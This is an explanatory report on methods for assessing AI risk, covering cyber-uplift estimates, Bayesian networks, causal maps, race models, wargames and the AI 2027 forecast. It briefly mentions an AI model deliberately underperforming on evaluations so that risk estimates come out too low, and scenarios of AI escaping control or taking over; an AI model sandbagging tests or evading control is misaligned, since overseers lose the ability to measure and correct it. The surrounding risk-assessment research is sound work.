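| Criminal groups | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per group each year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
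| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
| Damage per year | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

The $102 million baseline is a product of single best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution whose average is much higher, so the small gap between them does not show that AI adds almost nothing. The worst 5% of simulated outcomes contribute at least $87 million to that average. Murray and colleagues compared averages and found that the best AI of late 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in email fraud by amateurs. They had chosen the scenarios partly because they expected uplift, so this result is weak evidence of how often AI helps attackers in general.

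In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the expected damage fell. According to the simulated experts, current AI tools might hinder a skilled attacker. But their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges, which lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same. Part of the apparent fall may therefore come from how the language model expresses uncertainty.

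No single factor accounted for most of the uplift across the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, which is perhaps surprising because people often worry that AI will let criminals attack more frequently. The simulated experts mentioned that the greater risk of being caught and a lack of infrastructure limit the number of attempts.

The human and simulated experts can be compared on only one scenario. The simulated estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but for quantities such as the number of attackers they were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and this gap is a good reason to follow that advice.

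They consider the models more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which defences to strengthen first. For example, SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* describes how AI changed the obstacles facing a ransomware group, according to the human experts' estimates. Gaining more control over a machine was a bigger obstacle than moving from one machine to another without AI, but a smaller one with the AI of late 2025.

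### Asking for the total directly

In the comments on that post, one reader doubted that the chain was worth building. He would instead describe a model's abilities to cybersecurity experts and ask them how much damage it would cause each year. The experts can allow for effects that the multiplication leaves out, such as profitable attacks attracting more attackers and companies improving their defences once they lose enough money.

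The SaferAI researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who give a single total may each be imagining a different attack. They cited three older studies in which breaking a question into parts led to better estimates. They also want to know where the risk comes from, which a single total would not show. But they conceded that combining the narrow answers might lose whatever accuracy those answers had gained. The reader, unpersuaded, argued that if experts agree on every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree with the model that joins the steps, and that the published result does not show this disagreement.

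Halstead and Righetti (2025) used the direct approach in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. They asked experts to estimate the total damage in 2026 from worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves, and then to estimate it again assuming that a relevant AI capability was widely available. Under that assumption, the median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage roughly tripled, and expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small and the estimates were highly uncertain, so these figures do not show that direct questions are more accurate.

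The obvious test is to ask the same experts both kinds of question. SaferAI would like to do this and use the direct answers to find faults in the detailed model, but it has not had the time and money.

### Networks for setting thresholds

A chain that ends in dollars per year is hard to use for a regulator deciding whether a risk has become unacceptable. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) designed the approach in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* around that question. They reviewed the thresholds that AI companies have set for themselves and found that many depend on vague phrases such as "meaningful uplift" and few include numbers. One exception is the developer Magic, whose policy counts a model as critical if, among other things, it makes finding new software flaws at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker.

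One proposal uses a Bayesian network to combine test results, reports of real attacks and expert judgement into a probability that a threshold has been crossed. A government using the four-factor network might decide in advance to act if the chance of common attacks exceeds 50%. The initial estimate of 41% would not trigger action, but news that oversight is weak would raise it to 52.5%, and the government would act. If the government then learned that competition was only moderate, the estimate would fall to 40%.

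Jackson and colleagues' case study is phishing, the use of fake messages to trick people into revealing passwords or running harmful software. They consider how AI makes these messages more convincing and better targeted, and also how it helps defenders. Accounting for defenders is an advantage over SaferAI's cyber models, which assume that defences stay the same as AI improves. However, Jackson and colleagues do not propose a definitive threshold, while SaferAI has published estimates that others can check and dispute.

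### Harms outside the model

Nine scenarios cannot cover every kind of cyberattack, and each is narrower than it sounds. The ransomware baseline covers ten groups of ten people, out of the roughly 3,000 people the team assumed were carrying out such attacks. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe therefore saw many current estimates as lower bounds on total risk. A lower bound of $1 billion shows that a risk exceeds a limit of $500 million, but a lower bound of $100 million does not show that the risk is within that limit.

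The estimates may not even be a lower bound, since the risk models could overestimate the scenarios they include, for example by holding defences constant. Other omissions push the estimates down. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average, so the risk models probably understate risk where rare attacks do enormous damage. They also point out that all the risk models rely on the same kind of test. If testers fail to bring out an AI model's full abilities, or the AI model deliberately performs badly, every estimate will be too low.

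Interactions between scenarios are largely missing too. One of the nine concerns criminals who steal passwords and sell them to other criminals. Most of the harm occurs when the buyers use the passwords, and the team only roughly estimated that part. They suggest linking this model to others, so that the output of one attack becomes the input of the next, as in a real cascade. They do not claim that the method works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as labour market disruption, so the method could not be used to test Kasirzadeh's account of accumulated catastrophe.

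*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of coverage with a more systematic search for hazards. Assessors work through a system's capabilities, its specialised knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace pathways between the system and possible harms in both directions. An assessor might start with a system's access to a company's payments and ask what harm could follow, or start with a power cut and ask what an AI system would need in order to cause one. This should reveal some unprecedented dangers, which a selection based on common past attacks tends to miss. Murray and colleagues object that the method can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

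Wisakanto and colleagues also explain why nuclear methods need changing for AI. Engineers can calculate a power grid's failure rate from the known failure rates of its generators, transformers and breakers. A neural network has no comparable parts, and an AI system may fail in a way that nobody had put in the diagram. They therefore ask for likelihood and severity in broad bands, each covering roughly a factor of ten, instead of exact figures. The bands reflect uncertainty better than exact figures do, but multiplying them quickly increases that uncertainty. If an assessor knows each of three probabilities only to within a factor of ten, their product could span a factor of 1,000.

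### Adding loops and dependence

A standard Bayesian network cannot contain a loop. In the four-factor example, frequent attacks might lead to stronger oversight, which leads to better testing and fewer attacks. An arrow from attacks back to oversight would create a loop, and the probability of each variable in the loop would depend on itself.

The usual solution is to give each variable a date, so that attacks in one year affect oversight in the next. Suppose competition stays the same for two years, and oversight in the second year has a 30% chance of being weak if attacks were common in the first, and a 70% chance if they were rare. Attacks then have a 38% chance of being common in the second year if they were common in the first, and a 44% chance if they were rare. The second year adds only two probabilities to the original eight if the other tables stay the same, but eight if AI changes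 so quickly that every table needs revising. Jackson and colleagues' workshop paper suggests frequently replacing a static model instead, although participants doubted that the field had enough people and money to keep up.

Dependence between quantities needs a different tool. Suppose there will be either 100 or 900 attacks next year, with equal probability, and each will do either $0.1 million or $0.9 million in damage, also with equal probability. If the two are independent, the average total is $250 million. If the high numbers always occur together, perhaps because lucrative attacks attract more criminals, it is $410 million. Dependence changes the average of a product, though not of a sum:

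E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

Here Cov(X, Y) is the covariance, which is positive when high values of X and Y tend to occur together.

A copula is a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one without changing any of them:

F(x, y) = C(F₁(x), F₂(y))

F₁ and F₂ give the probability that each quantity is at or below a given value, F gives the probability that both are, and the copula C describes how the two quantities are linked. In the example, an analyst could keep both sets of 50% chances and specify that the quantities are both high or both low 80% of the time, which would make the average total $346 million. In a scenario model, she could link the number of attackers to the damage per attack in the same way and draw the two together in each round of the simulation.

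SaferAI chose not to use copulas because someone would have to estimate the strength of each link, and poor estimates could do more harm than good. Two copulas can also imply the same overall correlation but very different chances that both quantities are extreme in the same year, and such years are too rare for anyone to tell which copula is right. When the team could name the reason for a link, such as the attacker's skill, they preferred to add it to the network as a common cause, which an expert can discuss more easily than an abstract correlation. An option that takes less work is to calculate the total with no dependence and again with very strong dependence, and report both.

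Analysts can also build several models of the same risk and compare them, as weather forecasters do. The workshop paper suggests that agreement about which intervention works best may matter more than agreement about the exact damage. If one model estimates annual losses at $100 million and another at $1 billion, but both show that better backups would prevent more damage than better email filters, a hospital can still decide which to buy. However, models built from the same two benchmarks and the same experts' opinions could easily agree because they share mistakes.

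Comparing models is less helpful when a regulator needs assurance that a disaster is extremely unlikely. The US aviation regulator requires that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By contrast, the top of the simulated experts' range for ransomware damage with late-2025 AI is about 200 times the bottom. Touzet and colleagues found that all five safety-critical industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events. They argue that AI needs such guarantees too, but developers cannot yet provide strong ones because they do not understand their models' inner workings well enough.

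## Causal maps, simulations and role-play: modelling feedback over time

Causal maps, simulations and role-playing games handle feedback more directly than Bayesian networks and cross-impact matrices do. A Bayesian network can follow a feedback loop only if the analyst copies its variables for each period, and a cross-impact matrix can contain cycles but doesn't show when their effects occur. A causal map shows which influences form loops, and a simulation calculates how fast the loops run. In role-play, people decide how the actors respond.

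### Drawing the loops

To make a causal map, a group lists events related to an issue, sorts them into clusters, joins them with arrows, and looks for loops and for events with many connections. Koessler and Schuett give the example of a project to connect renewable energy to a local electricity grid. Missed deadlines, rising energy prices and tenants who don't sign up could all increase the project's costs, so cost overruns stand out as a major concern.

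Many maps also have a sign on each arrow. A plus means the two things it connects change in the same direction, and a minus means they change in opposite directions. A loop with an even number of minus signs is reinforcing, because a change comes back around the loop to strengthen itself. A loop with an odd number is balancing, because the change comes back to counteract itself.

The six influences in the four-factor example of competition, testing, attacks and oversight form three loops:

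- Intense competition weakens oversight, because governments hesitate to slow their own companies, and weak oversight lets competition intensify. This loop has two minus signs, so it is reinforcing.
- Stronger oversight makes testing more thorough, which reduces attacks, which reduces the demand for oversight. This loop has one minus sign, so it is balancing.
- Stronger oversight calms competition, which leaves more time for testing, which reduces attacks and then the demand for oversight. This loop has three minus signs, so it is also balancing.

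A reinforcing loop can also work in a government's favour. If oversight eases competition, companies have less reason to resist the next rule. The loops explain why changing a single score in the cross-impact matrix turned two stable worlds into a cycle. That score measured how strongly attacks affect oversight, and that influence is part of both balancing loops. But a map without strengths on its arrows cannot show which loop will dominate.

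Expert opinion supports some of the arrows. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, one anonymous expert wrote that racing between developers leads directly to more lobbying for deregulation, which is another way for competition to weaken oversight. Another expert traced some severe harms to companies cutting corners on safety. These comments show that informed people believe these effects are real, but not how strong they are.

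The sign of an arrow can also be uncertain. A 2023 map by Losi, which Koessler and Schuett reproduce, has a loop in which ineffective regulation reduces support for new regulation. After a wave of attacks, the public might demand stricter rules or decide that rules do not work. If the second reaction were stronger, the arrow from attacks to oversight would become negative, and both balancing loops would become reinforcing ones. The map would then have no balancing loop to stop a slide towards weak oversight and frequent attacks.

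Koessler and Schuett recommend that AI companies use causal mapping, particularly to study competition. They suggest, for instance, mapping the effects of outside audits. Mapping software allows anonymous contributions, which might help experts from rival companies work together. Koessler and Schuett caution that a causal map normally doesn't include likelihoods.

### A map of AI milestones

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) uses a causal map to look for early warnings of AI progress. The items on the map are milestones, and an arrow means that progress on one allows progress on another. A "canary" is a milestone that allows progress on many others, or a bottleneck that later progress has to pass through.

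Cremer and Whittlestone started from interviews with 25 experts, who described what prevented machine learning from matching an average adult at economically relevant tasks. They turned these limitations into milestones and drew the arrows between them themselves. They found three candidate canaries (early warning signs): representing the features of something separately so that a system can recombine them, flexible memory, and reasoning about things that cannot be seen, such as other people's intentions. They call the map "far from definitive" because experts are supposed to debate the arrows as part of the method.

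A canary is useful only if it leaves people time to act. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that reaching one could lead to very rapid further progress, and they leave estimating the time lags to later work. They also worry that a good map could speed up AI development by showing researchers what to work on.

The map makes some claims that researchers could now check. For example, it treats mathematical reasoning as dependent on the ability to represent features separately. AI has become far better at mathematics since 2021, so if researchers can find a way to measure that ability, they can see whether it came first.

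### Stocks, flows and delays

System dynamics, which the engineer Jay Forrester developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1950s, adds quantities and time to a causal map. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, and flows fill or drain it:

stock next month = stock this month + inflow − outflow

Suppose AI tools find 1,000 software flaws a month and programmers fix 800. The stock of unfixed flaws grows by 200 a month. Even if discoveries fall to 900, the stock still grows by 100 a month. In a full model, a computer repeats this calculation for every stock and lets each one affect the flows into the others.

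Delays matter most when a harm is growing quickly. If a harm grows by a fraction g each month and the response takes d months, the harm will be (1 + g)^d times as large when the response arrives.

| Monthly growth | Multiple after 3 months | Multiple after 6 months | Attacks a month when a six-month response must begin, to arrive by 100 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 56 |
| 25% | 2.0 | 3.8 | 26 |

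With 25% growth, a government that wants its response in place before attacks reach 100 a month has to start work on it when there are only 26. At that point, the problem may look too small to justify new rules.

A delay can also make a balancing loop oscillate. Suppose attacks grow by 25% a month under weak oversight and shrink by 25% a month under strong oversight, and the government switches six months after attacks cross 100 a month in either direction. Starting from 100, attacks climb to 381 a month before strong oversight takes effect. They drop below 100 in month 11, but strong oversight lasts until month 17, when there are only 16 a month. Oversight then weakens, and attacks pass 100 again in month 26. The cross-impact matrix produced a similar cycle of attacks, regulation and neglect, but this model also shows how long each stage lasts.

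The timetable is only as reliable as the invented numbers behind it. Epidemiologists can calibrate a flu model by choosing numbers that make its results match past weekly case counts, but there is no long record of how AI regulation affects cyberattacks. An uncalibrated simulation can show that a six-month delay could cause large swings, but not that such swings are likely.

### Races between simulated companies

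In an agent-based model, simulated actors each follow their own rules, and a computer works out what happens when they interact. This is useful when small differences between actors matter, as in this example with ten AI developers, adapted from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 model of riots. One developer skips testing whatever the others do, another skips it if at least one developer already has, another if at least two have, and so on up to nine. All ten end up skipping testing. But if the second developer instead waits until two others have skipped it, only the first does. The developers are almost the same on average in both cases, so a model of the average developer would not show the difference.

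Game theorists instead ask which choices would serve each actor best, given what the others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) takes this approach to a proposal that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made in September 2026. He wants to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. In the model, two companies continually choose a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, full speed. Each company's capability is a stock that accumulates from its past speeds. Safety also rises, at a fixed rate between 0 and 1. What matters is how far the leading company has outrun it:

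gap = higher of the two capabilities − safety

If safety rises by 0.4 a year, a year at full speed widens the gap by 0.6, and closing it again takes a pause of a year and a half.

In one pattern of behaviour in the model, called "pacing", the company behind always races. The leader races until it is a chosen distance ahead of safety, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. If the companies are level, they both pause when their lead over safety is fairly small but race when it is large. This suggests that a pause could hold if it started early and fail if it started late.

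*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that, in this two-company model, endless racing can be sustained when risk is low but not when it is high, and that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to maintain. The model takes the speed of safety progress as given, so it omits two feedback loops that could matter a great deal, in which racing helps safety research by supplying better AI tools or hurts it by drawing away staff.

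*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026) uses its own race model to estimate how much each of three influences drives racing over a calibrated "takeoff" period: a preference for earlier rewards, the share of a disaster's harm that falls on others, and the contest to come first. Calibration makes the assumptions explicit and lets readers compare the influences, but nobody has data from a completed takeoff to check the results against.

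Experiments can show whether people behave as such models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on their opponent's previous move, and players who were behind in the race chose the unsafe option more often.

Unsafe development can make sense for a player who is behind, even one who does not enjoy risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it carries a 30% chance of losing everything. The player who is behind has a 10% chance of winning by playing safe. Playing unsafe gives that player a 50% chance if no disaster happens, or 35% overall. The leader has a 70% chance by playing safe. Playing unsafe gives the leader a 90% chance if no disaster happens, but only 63% overall. The player behind should therefore gamble, and the leader should not. If the gamble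 succeeds, the positions reverse, and the former leader has a reason to gamble.

A small evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread among simulated players, reproduced the experiment's patterns using a few simple rules. This gives the model some support from human behaviour, but only from a laboratory game with no real companies at stake.

Researchers have also used language models as the players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested seven of them in races with two to five players. Before interpreting the models' choices, the researchers checked whether they remembered the rules, kept track of the game and calculated the rewards correctly. A model could know the rules well but be poor at the other two tasks. The effect of adding competitors depended on which model was playing. Humans varied more than the models, which tended towards extreme strategies. A planner who replaces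 people with language models may therefore miss some human reactions and mistake one model's behaviour for a general effect of competition.

### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Role-play removes the need to write down every reaction in advance. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) argues that no existing tool can reliably predict the future of AI. Expert predictions tend to be poor, partly because of hidden feedback. He thinks participatory methods, including role-play, may be the most promising way to widen the range of futures people consider, as long as the exercises are realistic and use good data.

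This view led to Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and technology companies, usually American and Chinese. In each turn, which represents about two years, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI projects. Teams can keep some choices secret. A team might recruit researchers, steal a rival's secrets or propose a treaty. Players can propose almost any policy, so a facilitator decides what happens, often using dice.

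Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, draw lessons from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Three facilitators reviewed their notes and separately listed what they had learned. A fourth author, who had not run any of the games, then led a session in which they grouped their points into themes. Several patterns recurred:

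- When companies published their research, they almost always ended up racing.
- Governments usually reacted to problems that had already appeared. A score for global stability, which started at 7 out of 10, typically fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.
- In "quite a few games", the side that was losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from deploying the most advanced AI.
- Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly, and usually at least one party broke it.
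- No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although facilitators offered this choice in almost all the games.

The last pattern is striking, especially since many players came from backgrounds where people are aware of AI safety concerns. If the games had been 43 independent trials of real companies, zero delays would suggest, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 7% of companies would wait. But the games all used the same rules, and a team near the end of a game may have little to gain from waiting, whereas a real company expects to still be operating the next year.

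Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they built the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early, so when governments fall behind in play, this is partly a result of the rules. To surprise players, the designers also made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, and later found that the game's pace was closer to reality than their own estimates.

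The facilitators' method of drawing lessons has further problems, most of which they acknowledge. They helped design the game, decided the outcomes of players' actions, and wrote the paper. They also shared lessons with one another between games, so their recollections are not independent. Written records exist for only 17 of the 43 games, and the paper uses phrases such as "quite a few" instead of counts. Most games took place in Britain or the US, and players were more comfortable portraying Western actors than Chinese ones. The finding that China usually behaved more responsibly than the US may therefore reflect how mostly Western players imagine China more than how China would actually behave.

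For these reasons, the games are weak evidence of how often anything would happen in the world, but better evidence that a certain reaction is possible. Once a player has thought of attacking the leader in a race, a government can ask whether its own plans would survive such an attack. To learn more about causes, researchers could randomly assign groups to play the game with or without inspections to verify a treaty, and compare how often players break the treaty.

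### Canada's national security exercise

A Canadian exercise used structured discussion to find similar gaps. On 26 March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa for a workshop run by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes how the organisers combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three patterns of competition into 30 possible futures. They chose five that raised neglected security problems, ranging from a stall in AI progress to a superintelligence that nobody can control.

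The group discussing the stall concluded that the spread of existing AI could by itself transform national security, and that security services might miss important changes because institutions adapt slowly. A plan that begins only when a much more capable model appears would fail in this future. Another group discussed AI somewhat short of human level and worried that people would forget how to do automated work by hand, leaving a gap in any emergency plan that relies on switching the AI off.

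The group that imagined a superintelligence under American control saw nuclear confrontation as the main risk, because a rival might strike before the gap in power grew too large. Participants said that a rival's beliefs about a country's AI could matter more than the AI's actual capabilities. They also discussed the possibility that the leading country might pretend to destroy its system and continue in secret.

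Intelligence Rising also produced attacks on the leader, but the two exercises do not strongly confirm each other, because participants in Ottawa received the organisers' description of the scenarios beforehand, and people who work on AI security have probably read many of the same arguments about pre-emptive attack. The agreement is a reason to plan for such attacks, but it does not show that they are likely.

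### One plan, tested with each technique

Suppose a ministry proposes that every new AI model will need a regulator's approval once companies report 100 AI-aided attacks a month. The regulator needs six months to hire staff.

A causal map can expose a loop that the ministry overlooked. Companies would lose money to approval delays, so they have a reason to report fewer attacks, which postpones the rule. A simulation can then estimate the size of this effect. If companies report only half of all attacks, the rule triggers at 200 real attacks a month instead of 100. With 25% monthly growth, there will be about 760 a month when the regulator is ready, compared with 381 under full reporting.

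The simulation includes under-reporting only because someone thought of it. In a role-play, the people playing companies might find another way around the rule, such as releasing every unfinished model in the month before approval becomes compulsory. The ministry could close that loophole by requiring approval for recent releases too, without knowing how many companies would have used it. To forecast how many would under-report, it would need records from comparable reporting schemes and would have to judge how closely AI companies resemble the firms in those schemes.

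## Detailed storylines, and the difference between plausible and probable

Most people come across scenarios as stories, and a well-told story can seem much more likely than it is. A scenario is consistent if all its parts could be true together. It is plausible if an informed reader accepts that each step could follow from the one before. It is probable only if it has a good chance of happening, which many consistent and plausible scenarios do not.

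Suppose a story about AI and hospitals has ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of coming true. The chance that all ten do is only 11%:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

Even so, if each detail can go only two ways, this is the most likely of the 1,024 possible stories. Changing any one detail gives a story with a 2.7% chance. A forecaster who publishes her single best guess therefore has an 89% chance of getting at least one detail wrong. She should also expect about eight of the ten details to come true, so it is fairer to grade her on how many details she got right than on whether the whole story happened.

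Vague scenarios have the opposite problem. "Criminals will use AI next year" is almost certain, but a hospital manager can't do much with it.

### Writing AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known storyline about advanced AI, came out in April 2025. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. The story opens in mid-2025 with AI agents that look impressive in theory but often bungle real tasks. During 2027, AI progresses from doing all the programming to being superintelligent.

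Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a simpler scenario in 2021 that correctly predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. For the new one, the team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then each following period until they reached an ending, after which they scrapped the draft and repeated the process.

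Writing a scenario in chronological order makes authors give each event a cause, but choosing the most likely next step each time doesn't always produce the most likely story. Suppose a government has a 60% chance of ignoring a warning and a 40% chance of acting on it. If it ignores the warning, three outcomes are equally likely, so each has a 20% chance overall. If it acts, one outcome is 90% likely, which gives it a 36% chance overall. A writer who chooses the more likely first step will miss the most likely story. Starting again after finishing a draft gives authors a chance to notice this.

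Kokotajlo and colleagues state that they aimed for predictive accuracy, not a particular ending. They first reached the "race" ending, in which AI kills humanity. They then wrote a "slowdown" ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. That outcome is still not very hopeful. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the team, explains that if developers succeed in giving AI the right goals, power by default goes to a small group of technology executives and US officials. The website presents the endings as a pair, but readers have no reason to give each a 50% chance, because the team reached the first by asking what would happen next and the second partly by looking for something better.

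### A most likely year is not a median

The title caused a lasting misunderstanding. When the story came out, the team considered 2027 the most likely single year for AI to reach human level (the mode), but their medians were later. A median is the date by which an event has a 50% chance of happening. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029, and the remaining 48% to later years. Her most likely single year is 2027, but her median is 2029, and she thinks the event has a 75% chance of coming after 2027.

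While the team was writing, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028. The team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, because changing it would have been annoying. Other members had medians as late as the early 2030s. The post suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning roughly a one-in-five chance of progress at least that fast.

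According to a comment on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, the team wrote in AI 2027's first footnote that the story showed "something like our mode". Many readers evidently missed it. When *My AI predictions for 2027* argued that progress would be slower, a reply on behalf of the team pointed out that they all expected it to take longer than 2027 too. In November 2025 the team added a clarification to the front page. Readers are more likely to remember a date in a forecast's title than probabilities in a footnote.

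### The team grades its own predictions

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the first months of the story with what had happened.

| Prediction for 2025 | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
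| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June | October |

Overall, they estimated that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised this to about 75% as more data came in. The result also depends on how they average. Giving each category of prediction equal weight produces 58% to 66%, while giving each prediction equal weight produces a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the lower figures, even though the higher ones would make their predictions look more accurate.

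They also judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace. This is weaker evidence, because they were grading their own predictions and some would be hard to get wrong, such as the prediction that AI agents would "struggle to get widespread usage".

The forecast was furthest off on its most important number, how much AI would speed up AI research. The whole story depends on that speed-up, which by the team's own estimate had reached only 17% of the predicted level. Much of the 65% came from benchmark scores, data centres and money, which could all have kept growing without AI doing much research.

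### A critic takes the model apart

The story came with a mathematical model of when AI would match the best programmers in AI research while working far faster and at lower cost. A computational physicist who writes as "titotal" published a long critique of the model in June 2025. *The practical value of flawed models* summarises the main criticisms and largely agrees with them.

The model concerns AI's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI can complete with a given success rate. The forecasters gave about a 40% chance to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes time T₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time:

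T₀ + T₀(1 − α) + T₀(1 − α)² + … = T₀ / α

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and α = 0.1, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. One reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date was still mid-2026. Since an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon can do almost nothing, much of the forecast clearly comes from the shape of the curve.

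Titotal also found that the team had fitted a curve to scores on a test of AI research skills but never used it in the simulation. A graph the team had shown the public did not match their model either. To show how weakly the data constrained the forecast, titotal drew six curves that could all arguably fit the data. Their predictions for when superhuman programmers would arrive ranged from within a year to never.

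Two of the forecasters accepted several corrections and paid titotal a $500 reward. They defended the accelerating curve by arguing that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. They also argued that estimating an important factor by judgement is better than leaving it out. Their revised model had medians of 2029 and 2030, but it still gave a 25% to 40% chance of superhuman programmers by the end of 2027, which they maintained was a serious possibility.

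Titotal's main objection has held up well. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that using time horizons in this way had "huge weaknesses", including that people disagree about the shape of the curve and so get vastly different dates. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

### The November 2026 update

After publication, the team's forecasts moved later, then earlier again. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that could replace a company's programmers was late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the story, moved it to mid-2028.

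The largest change followed a report on Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, AI's contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

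Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

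The 80% is METR's guess, and the public version of the report leaves out key evidence on what caused the acceleration. Other assumptions about how hard the test questions are give total speed-ups from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9. If AI caused 80% of the increase in each case, it alone could have sped up work by a factor of anywhere from 1.08, which is barely noticeable, to more than 2.5. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions that range from widespread scepticism to AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's view that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

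The update makes the story's timing look better than it did in February, when its prediction about the speed-up of research was the furthest off. It does not support the model that titotal criticised, because the new evidence comes from different measurements. It also provides little evidence about the two endings, which depend on what governments and AI systems do later.

The update also shows that a careful model can be badly wrong. Three months earlier, the team's most aggressive distribution had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. The original story was closer than the later model, but one success does not show that stories forecast better than models.

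### AI 2040 describes a future its authors want

In July 2026, AI Futures Project published a different kind of scenario, *AI 2040*, in which the US and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, all AI research becomes public, and superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. *AI 2040* calls this plan "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". The authors want the agreement to happen and describe the effects they think it would actually have.

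Grading *AI 2040* the way Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the earlier story would therefore be a mistake. If no agreement comes in 2029, the recommendation will have failed politically, but the predictions about its effects will remain untested.

The reason for choosing a story is what the AI Futures Project calls "scenario scrutiny", in which trying to write a detailed, believable account of a policy succeeding exposes gaps and side effects that a list of proposals hides. The organisation thinks most AI policy proposals would fail this test. The argument is sensible, but a skilled writer can make a bad plan look good, especially if she wants it to work.

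### What stories do to people's estimates

Adding a detail to an event can never make it more likely, but it often makes it seem more likely, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In April 1982, researchers asked 245 Canadian students to estimate the chances of events in the following year. Some estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and others the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The earthquake is only one way the flood could happen, but the earthquake story got the higher average estimate, 3.1% against 2.2%.

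That July, the researchers repeated the test with 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work.

| Event in 1983 | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% |
| The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% |
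| Oil prices rise dramatically, and US consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |

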